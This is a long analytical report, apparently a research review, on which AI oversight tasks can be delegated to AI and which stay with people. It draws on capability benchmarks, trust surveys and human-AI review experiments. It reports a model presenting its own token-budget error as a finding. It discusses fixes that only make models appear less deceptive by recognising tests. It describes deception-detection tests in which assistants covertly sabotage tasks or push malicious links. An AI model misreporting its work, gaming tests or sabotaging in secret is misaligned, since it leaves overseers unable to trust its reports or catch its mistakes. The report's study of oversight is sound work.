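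A low success rate matters little when a program can reject bad answers. An agent that succeeds half the time will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 97% of the time, and the program will pick out the attempt that worked. The agent gains less if it fails some tasks every time, as GPT-5 did. Unsupervised work usually has no such program. If an agent decides 1,000 customer requests a day and gets 80% right, it makes 200 mistakes, and someone has to check all 1,000 decisions to find them. At 99% it makes ten, which may be tolerable for refunds but not for requests to see another customer's records.

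Companies therefore need the stricter figure when an AI system is the last check. In the opening case, the AI reviewer has to decide whether the safety test is sound, and no program will reject a wrong answer.

### METR's judgement tasks

METR's November update also included two tasks without automatic scoring. One was the evaluation-design task on which METR's staff found none of the models' work useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

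Accounts of the evaluation-design results differ. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgement, while Newsroom America reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 as borderline above the bar. That rating is compatible with the staff finding no design useful, because a design can meet a minimum standard without being one a researcher wants to run. If so, a company could ask a model for a list of possible tests but would still need a person to decide which were worth running.

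The philosophical arguments probably came from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) also used in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. No experiment can show how good a philosophical argument is, so a test like this has to compare the model's ratings with somebody's opinion. A model could lose marks because it reasons badly or because it disagrees with the raters, and the score alone doesn't show which.

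METR (2026) found more specific failures of judgement in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In June, METR gave the model its 38 hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But in a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. It also sometimes misread detailed instructions. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

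By September Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 at verifiable tasks, based mainly on its results in a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR was uncertain but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, though METR approved the final text.

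Better models help researchers long before they can replace them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so it was roughly 1.8 times as fast. But a script's speed can be measured directly, so the pilot doesn't show whether Fable 5 would save as much time on a task that depends on judgement.

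Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to verify. METR can add longer programming tasks and time people on them. But to test research judgement, it has to find experts who have time to read each answer and who agree on what makes an answer good.

### Epoch AI's own staff tasks

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work that Epoch AI's own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They marked the results against Epoch's standards for its employees. The best models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

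Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the work. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and were worse at picking up a pattern from examples. For example, Fable 5.1 saw many graphics in Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

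In one failure particularly relevant to oversight, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented this as an important finding about what the models could do. The second agent in the opening case could make the same kind of mistake. If its fake customer database failed to load, the company's agent would give away no records, and the second agent would report that it was safe.

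In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real Epoch tasks. The six included the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of general capabilities. None of the six met the standard for employees.

Epoch is a small research organisation, and its staff set the tasks, so other employers might get different results. The test is also biased towards tasks that AI fails. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the test will always consist of tasks they still fail. Measuring how quickly AI is replacing Epoch's staff therefore also requires counting the removed tasks.

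Internal company figures are also well below those expected from benchmarks. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks its employees assigned than on METR's original tasks. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated. But he compares company data with horizons inferred from other benchmarks, so the inference could account for part of the gap.

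AI may also be improving more slowly at work outside programming. Epoch AI found an acceleration in programming and mathematics but not on WeirdML, where models had no access to external tools. This may be because developers had not concentrated their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of test. However, Epoch had only about a year of earlier results for comparison, so it could have missed an acceleration.

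### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A checker who doesn't know the answer should say so. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models do this on factual questions. It takes the questions a model couldn't answer correctly and calculates how often the model guessed instead of declining to answer. It calls this share the "hallucination rate".

| Model | Effort setting | When tested (2026) | Hallucination rate |
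|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | Late October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | Late October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | Late October | 4% |

Artificial Analysis published these figures in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The rate doesn't measure a model's knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions. If the first also tries to answer 59% of the other 40, it gives about 24 wrong answers, so 28% of the answers it gives are wrong. If the second tries only 4% of them, it gives one or two wrong answers, and fewer than 3% of its answers are wrong. Because the second model declines nearly all the questions it can't answer correctly, a person can handle those instead.

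Margondai and colleagues cite research that traces guessing to how developers train and test models. If a test gives one mark for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, a model should always guess to maximize its expected score. They also cite a 2024 study in which language models tended to state 80–100% confidence whether or not they were right, though that study is too old to describe today's models.

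The range from 4% to 59% suggests that how often a model guesses depends partly on its developer's choices, and that some developers have already reduced guessing. An overseer therefore has reason to choose a reviewing model by its guessing rate as well as its ability. But a low rate on factual questions doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise when it can't judge a safety test. The figures compare models only with one another, so they don't show how often a person would guess.

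### AI as a safety researcher

The most direct evidence on whether AI could take over part of its own supervision comes from tests of how well it does safety research, which means finding and correcting dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Three studies published between August and October 2026 seem at first to contradict one another.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents tried to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users or agree with them). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

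*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models could choose good experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 experts designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the result. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the growth was steady, AI matched the best human attempts less than four months before Opus 5.5.

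*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang tested three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower.

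TASTE has only 92 pairs, so luck can noticeably affect scores. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. The best model's 60% is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below 50% doesn't show that a model prefers bad proposals. The gap between that 60% and the human score of 77% is probably too large to be explained by luck in the choice of pairs, though the human figure is an estimate.

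### Why the results can all be true

In TasteVal, the model saw what each experiment produced before choosing the next one. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' agents could measure whether a method had reduced deception, and drop it if it hadn't. A model taking TASTE has to choose between two proposals without running either. The feedback argument would predict these results, but they also show that AI's advantage over people can vary within a single job. The same model could be better than experts at pursuing a research project and worse at deciding which project to pursue.

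Many attempts can make up for poor judgement when results can be measured reliably. Suppose an AI system tries 100 random ideas, each with a one in 20 chance of working. It has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. A researcher whose ideas work one time in five, but who has time to try only five, has a 67% chance. If each had to submit a single untested idea, the researcher's would be four times as likely to work.

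This strategy depends on how good the measurement is. Suppose one idea in 100 makes a model appear less deceptive without changing what it does, perhaps by teaching it to recognise the test. A search through 100 ideas has a 63% chance of including at least one like this, and it may score best. The more ideas an AI system tries, the more it matters that someone has checked what the test measures. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' title describes the failures as well characterised, so most of that checking had been done before the agents started.

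The studies also use different standards of success. TasteVal compares how much computing it took to make progress on a problem, while TASTE compares a model's choices with those of experts, who could be wrong. A model with better judgement than the experts might lose marks for disagreeing with them. The other evidence makes this unlikely to be the main reason models lose marks. Mythos 5 focused on the wrong measures of success and GPT-6 Astra mistook its own error for a discovery, and neither failure is a matter of taste. Researchers could carry out both proposals in each pair and see which produced more, but that would take months and might not settle the question for proposals whose benefits are far off.

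### Forecasting, where the gap nearly closed in a year

Forecasting world events also takes judgement, and it may take months to find out who was right. Until recently, people were clearly better at it. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports the latest of Metaculus's contests between professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs, or bots. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The difference was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

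AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI system had won it before.

This is a reason not to treat judgement as a single ability that AI will acquire last. Forecasts are slow to check, but people rarely dispute the results. Developers can also test methods on a large stock of old questions with known answers, provided that the model hasn't already learned what happened. Research proposals lack both advantages. Nobody carries out most of the rejected ones, and experts disagree about some of the results. If that explains the difference, AI should improve sooner at slow tasks with clear outcomes than at tasks whose outcomes people dispute. This is only a plausible guess, because it rests on one example of each kind.

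AI forecasts could already help a company estimate how likely a new agent is to cause an incident within six months. The company should compare these forecasts with its own record of incidents, since world events may be easier to forecast than the behaviour of a new system. The company would still have to decide how much risk to accept, and forecasting scores are not relevant to that decision.

### Which oversight tasks these results leave with people

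People have the clearest advantage in choosing which safety research to pursue. The gap in TASTE is large, and newer models didn't narrow it. But TASTE is a single test with 92 pairs, marked against expert opinion. A laboratory could reasonably keep these decisions with people for now and run a larger version of the test on each major model. It could also let AI systems run quick trials of several proposals first, so that people have some results when they choose.

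The argument for having people design safety tests is weaker, because METR's ratings of the models' designs have risen within a year. In the opening case, the company could let the second agent draft 20 tests and have a person choose and correct a few. It should expect to revisit that arrangement within months. By then, the reason to keep it may be shared blind spots more than the quality of the drafts.

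Someone also has to decide what to measure, and to notice when a result comes from a broken experiment. The evidence that AI does this badly consists mostly of individual failures, such as the token budget error, and nobody has measured how often they happen. Human checks are worth keeping even if such failures are rare, because a person can often guard against them quickly by asking how many runs returned no answer or by reading a few transcripts from runs that passed.

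Once people have defined a failure and can measure it, there is much less reason to reserve for them the work of finding ways to reduce it. AI systems now do this work better than experienced researchers, at least on small models. People who insisted on doing it themselves would probably correct fewer faults. They would do more good by testing whether the best-performing method also works on larger models and in situations that the agents never measured.

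Approving a release or an irreversible action requires high reliability in cases where no program can catch a mistake. METR's time horizons don't measure this reliability, because METR reports them at 50% and 80% success rates and mostly for tasks that a program can score. A company therefore has no good measurement to justify leaving these approvals to AI alone. It would also need to know how often its human approvers catch bad releases, since even experienced engineers may not catch them 99% of the time.

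## Work that depends on trust: surveys and experiments

Even if AI systems became reliable enough to approve releases by themselves, customers and regulators might still want a person to do it. Benchmarks and expert forecasts are little help in predicting this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for example, told researchers estimating when full automation would arrive to ignore any part of an occupation in which being human is an advantage in itself. The evidence on trust-dependent tasks comes mostly from surveys of what people would hand over to AI and experiments on how they react when they learn that a machine did the work.

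### Four meanings of trust

People who say they trust a human worker more than an AI system may have any of these things in mind:

- Competence: they believe the worker will do the job well.
- Relationship: they want another person to understand them or care about them.
- Accountability: they want somebody they can blame, dismiss or take to court.
- Independence: they want somebody who doesn't serve a party with a stake in the result.

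Better AI could supply competence, if someone measures it and people believe the measurements. It could also supply part of a relationship, since a well-written reply can make someone feel heard. But some people who have lost a parent want a reply from a person who has too, and better writing will not satisfy them. Relationship and accountability roughly match Susskind's preference and moral limits on automation, respectively.

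Improving a model doesn't provide accountability. A court can make the company behind it pay damages, possibly far more than an individual employee could afford, but that won't satisfy people who want the decision-maker to face consequences.

Independence has even less to do with ability, because it depends on who trained the model, who pays for it and who can change its instructions. An AI auditor from a rival developer might be more independent than the company's own safety staff, so people don't have a natural advantage.

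### What people would hand over to an AI agent

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults between April and July. They wrote 45 scenarios covering nine areas of life, including travel, personal finance, work and mental health. Each respondent read one scenario from each area and said how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if the system could do all of it.

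Respondents also rated how much they would trust different workers with the task, on a five-point scale. An AI agent averaged 3.02, a human worker 3.41 and a team of both 3.43. When asked how far AI should lead such a team, their average answer was 2.65, slightly below the middle of the scale. They wanted AI to do the entire task in 15% of answers, none of it in 16%, and something in between in the rest. Trust in AI was lowest for mental health and emotional support, at 2.49, and 32% of the answers there rejected any AI involvement.

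All the respondents had used AI, and 62% had a positive attitude towards it, so the wider public might trust it less. They were also judging imaginary agents. The survey measured trust as a single thing, so a score of 3.02 could reflect doubts about competence, a wish for human company or a suspicion about whom the agent serves. Wheeler and colleagues asked separately whether the agent might put its provider's business goals ahead of the user's needs, a question about independence, but they left the answers out of their main model of what makes people want automation.

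Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but to ask before confirming any. However, only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the AI did. More respondents may have wanted this, since nobody prompted them to mention it. Still, the written answers are weak evidence that people generally insist on a final say.

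### Jobs that people would keep human

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard asked 2,357 American adults to rate a sample of 940 occupations twice, to separate doubts about AI's performance from objections of principle. Respondents first considered AI as it is now, then imagined AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes the study.

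The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with better and cheaper AI. According to Friis and Riley's abstract, reproduced in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), people oppose automating another 12% however good AI becomes, because they find it morally repugnant. People don't support automating the remaining 30% or so even with better AI, but they don't rule it out on principle.

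On a seven-point scale of repugnance toward automating a job, clergy scored 5.91 and childcare workers 5.86, while file clerks scored 2.17. Athletes scored 5.52, presumably because few people want to watch machines compete. Administrative law judges and hearing officers, who rule on disputes between citizens and government agencies, scored 5.62, almost the same as marriage and family therapists. Fraud examiners are among the occupations where Friis and Riley see a conflict between what AI can do and what people will allow. Of the jobs they mention, those of hearing officers and fraud examiners are the most like overseeing AI, so the public may also object in principle to automating some oversight tasks.

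Small differences between jobs' scores mean little, because the survey collected 23,570 ratings, or about 25 for each occupation. According to the abstract, the jobs people want to protect tend to pay more and to employ disproportionately many White and female workers. A government that turned these feelings directly into rules would therefore protect many people who are already well paid.

Workers are fairly willing to give up parts of their own jobs. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), workers were positive about AI agents automating 46.1% of the tasks they do, even after considering job loss and reduced enjoyment. Someone may want a human therapist but be happy for AI to handle the invoices. Surveys about whole occupations don't separate these tasks, and oversight jobs contain a similar mixture.

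### The same message with a different label

People can rate the same work lower when they think AI produced it, which suggests that their doubts about AI are not only about quality. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described emotional situations and received replies written by AI. Participants who were told that a person had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive, but they rated it lower if they suspected that the person had used AI to help.

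The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. According to ScienceBlog, participants would wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get an AI reply immediately.

The penalty for an AI label can be fairly small. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated the quality of written advice at an average of 3.91 when it was labelled as written by a person and 3.60 when it was labelled as written by AI, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Yet whatever the label, they thought the advice actually written by AI showed more motivational empathy, roughly the wish to help, than the advice written by people.

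People can prefer a human source and still like the AI's work better. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between two decks of cards, accurately labeled "HUMAN" and "AI". Each participant imagined a painful event, such as their father's death, then picked a deck and read a reply from it. Across three studies, people chose the human deck 57% to 62% of the time, but in the first two they rated the AI replies almost a point higher on a seven-point scale.

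The human replies in those two studies came from undergraduate research assistants. In the third, they came from trained crisis responders and other people whose replies had earned high ratings, and AI's lead shrank to about a fifth of a point. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) found in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that AI also beat crisis responders when raters knew who had written each reply. But the raters were reading replies to someone else's troubles, and a person in distress may care more about who is answering.

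Together, these experiments are good evidence that some people value a human source for its own sake, so better wording won't remove the preference entirely. Participants mostly judged single messages, so the experiments don't show how strong the preference would be over years with the same doctor or adviser.

### What the EPOCH list can support

Two MIT Sloan researchers, Isabella Loaiza and Rigobon, approached the question from the other side, by listing what people contribute to work. MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI’s shortcomings* presents their five groups of capabilities, which spell EPOCH:

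- Empathy and emotional intelligence
- Presence, networking and connectedness
- Opinion, judgement and ethics
- Creativity and imagination
- Hope, vision and leadership

Loaiza and Rigobon grouped about 19,000 work tasks into 750 clusters. They scored each cluster for how much it relies on these capabilities, how easily AI could replace the worker, and how much AI could help. Then they compared the scores with changes in American employment from 2016 to 2024. Work that relied on any of the five groups of capabilities tended to grow. Hope had the largest effect, followed by opinion. Work that AI could replace or speed up tended to shrink.

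This is weak evidence about what AI can't do. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so most of the growth happened before employers had anything like today's models. Employers may have hired more nurses because the population was ageing, for example, whether or not a machine could comfort a patient. Loaiza and Rigobon scored tasks for human capabilities but didn't test AI on those tasks. Some of the limits they assign to AI already look dated. For example, they say it can't reach far beyond its training data, but it has since solved open mathematical problems.

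The list also mixes up different reasons for keeping people in a job. Creativity is an ability in which AI can catch up, while presence is partly about relationships. Loaiza's more durable point, about opinion and ethics, is that people sometimes act because something ought to be done, even when the data suggest it won't work. She and Rigobon give women's suffrage as an example. The list omits independence, which may matter more than imagination for an overseer.

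### What people say, what AI can do and what people use

In medicine, preference and ability can be far apart. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a *Science* study of MAI-DxO, a system that asks for information about a patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the system's results on 304 very hard published cases and a separate set of more typical emergency cases.

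| Who made the diagnosis | Very hard cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians with textbooks and online references | 36% | Not given separately |
| Physicians without them | 22% | Not given separately |
| Physicians, all that is reported | – | 47% |

The cases were simulations, and each physician worked alone, without the specialists a hospital would consult. Nobody has yet shown that patients do better with the system. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital comparing the system's assessments of real patients with physicians' assessments. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss. Yet in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people wanted AI to do the whole task in only 10% of answers about physical health. They answered before Microsoft published its results, and some may have wanted a doctor for reasons other than accuracy, so they weren't necessarily misjudging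 AI's ability.

What people use AI for also differs from what they say they trust it with. Wheeler and colleagues cite research showing that more than 70% of ChatGPT conversations are about things other than work, mostly practical guidance, finding information and help with writing. This shows that many people take everyday advice from AI without first deciding that it deserves their trust, though it doesn't show how many seek emotional support. Even in the survey's mental health scenarios, where trust was lowest, respondents accepted at least a little AI help in about two-thirds of their answers.

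People can also use AI less than they should. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers to sort images with AI recommendations. An evaluator's feedback could win them a longer contract. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on AI, the workers followed its recommendations less often and did worse work. Someone paid to oversee AI has a similar reason to avoid looking replaceable, and might overrule a correct warning to prove that they still contribute. A company should therefore judge its reviewers by the errors they catch, and avoid rewarding them simply for disagreeing with the AI.

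### Does reluctance fade with familiarity?

Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task. The effect was modest, about 0.16 points on a five-point scale, after allowing for trust, expected savings and other factors. How often people used language models in general made no clear difference. Using AI for a task may reassure people, or people who already liked the idea may have been more likely to try it. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

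Friis and Riley's results also suggest that much of the reluctance could fade, since support nearly doubled when people imagined better AI. But their respondents had to accept that the AI was better. In real life, people also hear about its failures, and the more they encounter AI, the more chances they have to see it fail. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it still did better than people.

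Concern in the Pew surveys grew just as chatbots were becoming part of daily life, which also counts against the simple idea that people worry less about AI as they get used to it. Wenger and colleagues' card experiment is harder to interpret. Participants had up to 20 chances to learn that they liked the AI replies better, and they still chose people more often overall. But their preference for AI could have grown during the session without changing that overall result.

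Reluctance will probably fade most where it comes from doubts about competence, because people can check results such as whether a travel booking was right. Familiarity seems much less likely to solve problems of accountability or independence. Ten years of pleasant conversations with a company's chatbot wouldn't make it a neutral judge of that company, and might make users too ready to believe it.

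### Trust in four oversight tasks

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Signing one off requires competence, accountability and independence. AI may become better than people at finding gaps in the argument, so a company could let it do most of the reading. The signature makes a named person answerable for the decision, but if that person lacks the time or knowledge to refuse, it only determines who will be blamed.

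Hearing from a whistleblower depends more on the relationship and the listener's independence. Rubin and colleagues found that people consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement, and a frightened whistleblower may do the same. Others might find it easier to send the first message to an AI, late at night. An oversight body could offer both, as long as the AI doesn't run on the accused company's systems and a person takes over quickly. The whistleblower will eventually need a person with the authority to open an investigation and protect their job.

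In negotiations between rival states or companies, neither side is likely to accept an AI negotiator that the other built, however able, because each would worry about hidden instructions. Wheeler and colleagues also cite experiments in which consumers who let a weaker model bargain for them got systematically worse deals, so the side with the weaker model would have good reason to refuse to let AI negotiate. AI can still draft proposals and work out what each would require a side to give up. A jointly inspected model might serve as a mediator, since human mediators have loyalties too. But a government would still need representatives who can commit it to an agreement and answer for the terms at home.

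Reporting to the public depends above all on independence, which is why some developers now give outside evaluators a place inside the company. The label experiments suggest that readers may think less of a sound safety report if they learn that AI wrote it, and hiding the fact would be worse if they found out. But the experiments used personal advice and emotional support, so the results may not carry over to safety reports, where readers may not expect warmth. An evaluator could reduce the risk by stating what AI did, publishing the evidence and naming a person to answer questions. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* makes a similar recommendation for medicine: AI can supply considerate wording, but patients must be able to identify the professional responsible when advice requires clinical judgement.

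### Why acceptance doesn't show that an overseer works

None of these surveys measured whether a human overseer catches mistakes. Respondents trusted a team of a person and an AI more than an AI alone, but they were rating a hypothetical team and had no information about how often the person would notice or introduce an error.

Having a physician review an AI's diagnoses might make patients more comfortable without making the diagnoses more accurate. Suppose, using Microsoft's figures, that a hospital gives MAI-DxO 100 very hard cases and it gets 83 right. A physician reviews every diagnosis and changes ten of them. If four changes correct a mistake and six replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, the hospital ends up with 81 correct diagnoses. If the physician approves everything, the total stays at 83. The review improves accuracy only if the physician corrects more diagnoses than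 they make wrong. Microsoft compared the system with physicians working separately, so its results don't show whether a reviewing physician would do so.

Companies have an incentive to do only what it takes to get people to accept AI. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary advises business leaders to preserve "human touchpoints" in morally sensitive tasks and to frame AI carefully as helping workers instead of replacing them. This may be sensible advice for winning customers over, but a company could follow it fully while its employee approves every decision without reading it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, could produce the same result even with a conscientious employee.

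An ineffective overseer can also do harm by reassuring people. Customers who would refuse to let an unsupervised agent handle their records may agree if they hear that a person approves its actions. If that person can't tell a safe action from a dangerous one, the customers have taken on a risk they meant to avoid.

Acceptance is still a legitimate reason to employ someone. A patient who wants to hear a diagnosis from a doctor gets something of value even if the doctor doesn't make it more accurate. But a company that keeps a person for this reason should say so, and not count that person as a safeguard until it has measured how many errors they catch.

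## Experiments on people checking AI output

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which people worked with an AI system. Some also recorded how the AI did alone, which shows whether adding a person improved the results.

### What the older experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The researchers expressed every difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g) to combine results recorded in different units.

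People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.64). But on average, people and AI together did slightly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23), so an employer who cared only about performance should have used only the better one.

Combining people and AI gave better results than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that showed both patterns, with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task.

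| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Participants who could barely tell a fake review from a real one also couldn't tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

When people had to choose between fixed options, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). Combinations seemed to do better when people created something, such as a text or an image, but only 34 results were of that kind and the gain could be chance. The loss on fixed choices is discouraging for oversight, because approving or rejecting an output is a choice of that kind. In more than 95% of the systems, a person also made the final decision after seeing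 the AI's advice, which is roughly what laws on human oversight tend to require. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job in advance.

Most of the systems were much simpler than today's language models, and the results varied enormously, so the averages don't apply directly to a current model. The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI alone in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers and finds the same pattern. People do better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but the combination does worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters measured the AI by itself. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in it are probably well behind current ones. Experiments that divided the work between people and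 AI had better results, though they may have differed in other ways.

### A test on 1,886 questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether people could still contribute when the AI was clearly stronger. They collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including hard science questions, fact-finding, long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each item 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. More than 420 people recruited online answered the same items. They could search the web but could not see the AI's answers. At least three people answered each item, spending about three minutes on it, and the researchers used the majority answer.

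The researchers dropped one source because the AI scored 98% on it, leaving almost no room for improvement. They used 40% of the remaining items to work out when to rely on people, then tested the resulting rules on the other 952.

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People (majority answer) | 49.9% |
| AI | 68.9% |
| Best combination | 69.3% |

The combination outscored the AI by about four questions out of 952, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from luck.

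People had little room to improve on the AI's accuracy. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, so even someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored about 78%. If people and the AI had made their mistakes independently, people would have been right on half of the AI's errors, and the ceiling would have been about 84%. The actual ceiling was lower because people tend to get the same questions wrong as the AI. Some of the 8.9% must also be lucky guesses, which nobody could pick out in advance.

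Xu and colleagues tried to find these items using the AI's confidence. The simplest rule keeps the AI's answer if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise uses the people's answer. This works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, and often its confidence was just as high. Even when its confidence is low, the AI may still be more likely to be right than people are. If it has a 60% chance of being right and people have a 50% chance, using the people's answer makes an error more likely. The rules therefore kept the AI's answer on 93–99% of items.

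### Help that worked mainly when the AI was right

Xu and colleagues then gave people help on the items where the AI was least confident. In one version, participants saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On 122 test items, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

Most of the gain in participants' accuracy came from accepting the AI's correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on items the AI had answered correctly. On items it had got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, an increase that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, participants still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. Reviewers who improve in this way benefit from learning from the AI, but they add little protection against its mistakes.

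The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by pointing to the passage in a long story that answered the question. They did harm on tedious items, where people with a suggestion used it as a shortcut, while people working alone reasoned carefully.

In another version, the AI split each question into an average of nine smaller ones and passed on those it was unsure about. This worked well for questions that required several separate facts. On the 20 fact-finding items, it scored 55%, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the AI alone. But it scored zero on the 17 deception items. In one of them, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. The AI split this item into ten questions on topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

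### Spotting a deceptive assistant

Of the nine sources, the deception items are the closest to real oversight. Participants read a transcript and decided whether the AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious.

| What the assistant might be doing | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a user towards an unsafe action (Hidden Agenda) | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Persuading a user of something false (Web of Lies) | 73.3% | 81.7% |
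| Sabotaging a task in secret (SHADE-Arena) | 42.2% | 57.8% |

On the first set, people beat the AI by one transcript out of 60. Both did poorly on the sabotage test. About two-thirds of the transcripts in that test contained sabotage, so someone who answered "suspicious" every time would have beaten them both.

On the deception items, the AI was no more confident on average when it was right than when it was wrong. The researchers tried 39 ways of calculating its confidence, and none predicted whether it was right noticeably better than chance. A company that has a person review only its AI checker's low-confidence verdicts would therefore miss many of the cases in which the checker has been fooled.

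A more hopeful result is that people and the AI missed different things. In Hidden Agenda, people caught social manipulation that the AI missed, such as an assistant steering the conversation to obtain a researcher's email address. The AI caught technical threats that people missed, such as links disguised as study materials. In SHADE-Arena, people recognised familiar kinds of fraud, while the AI noticed wrong amounts buried in routine transfers. A company could divide the checking between people and AI by type of threat instead of by confidence, but these patterns come from a few dozen transcripts and need testing on new ones.

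A stronger model would probably leave fewer errors for people to find than GPT-5-mini did. Expert reviewers might find more of the errors, especially in the science questions, where the participants did badly. The study can't show which effect would be larger.

### Following the machine, and ignoring it

Automation bias can lead a person to act on wrong advice or to overlook a problem the machine didn't flag. The second error matters more when a person reviews outputs that an AI checker has already passed.

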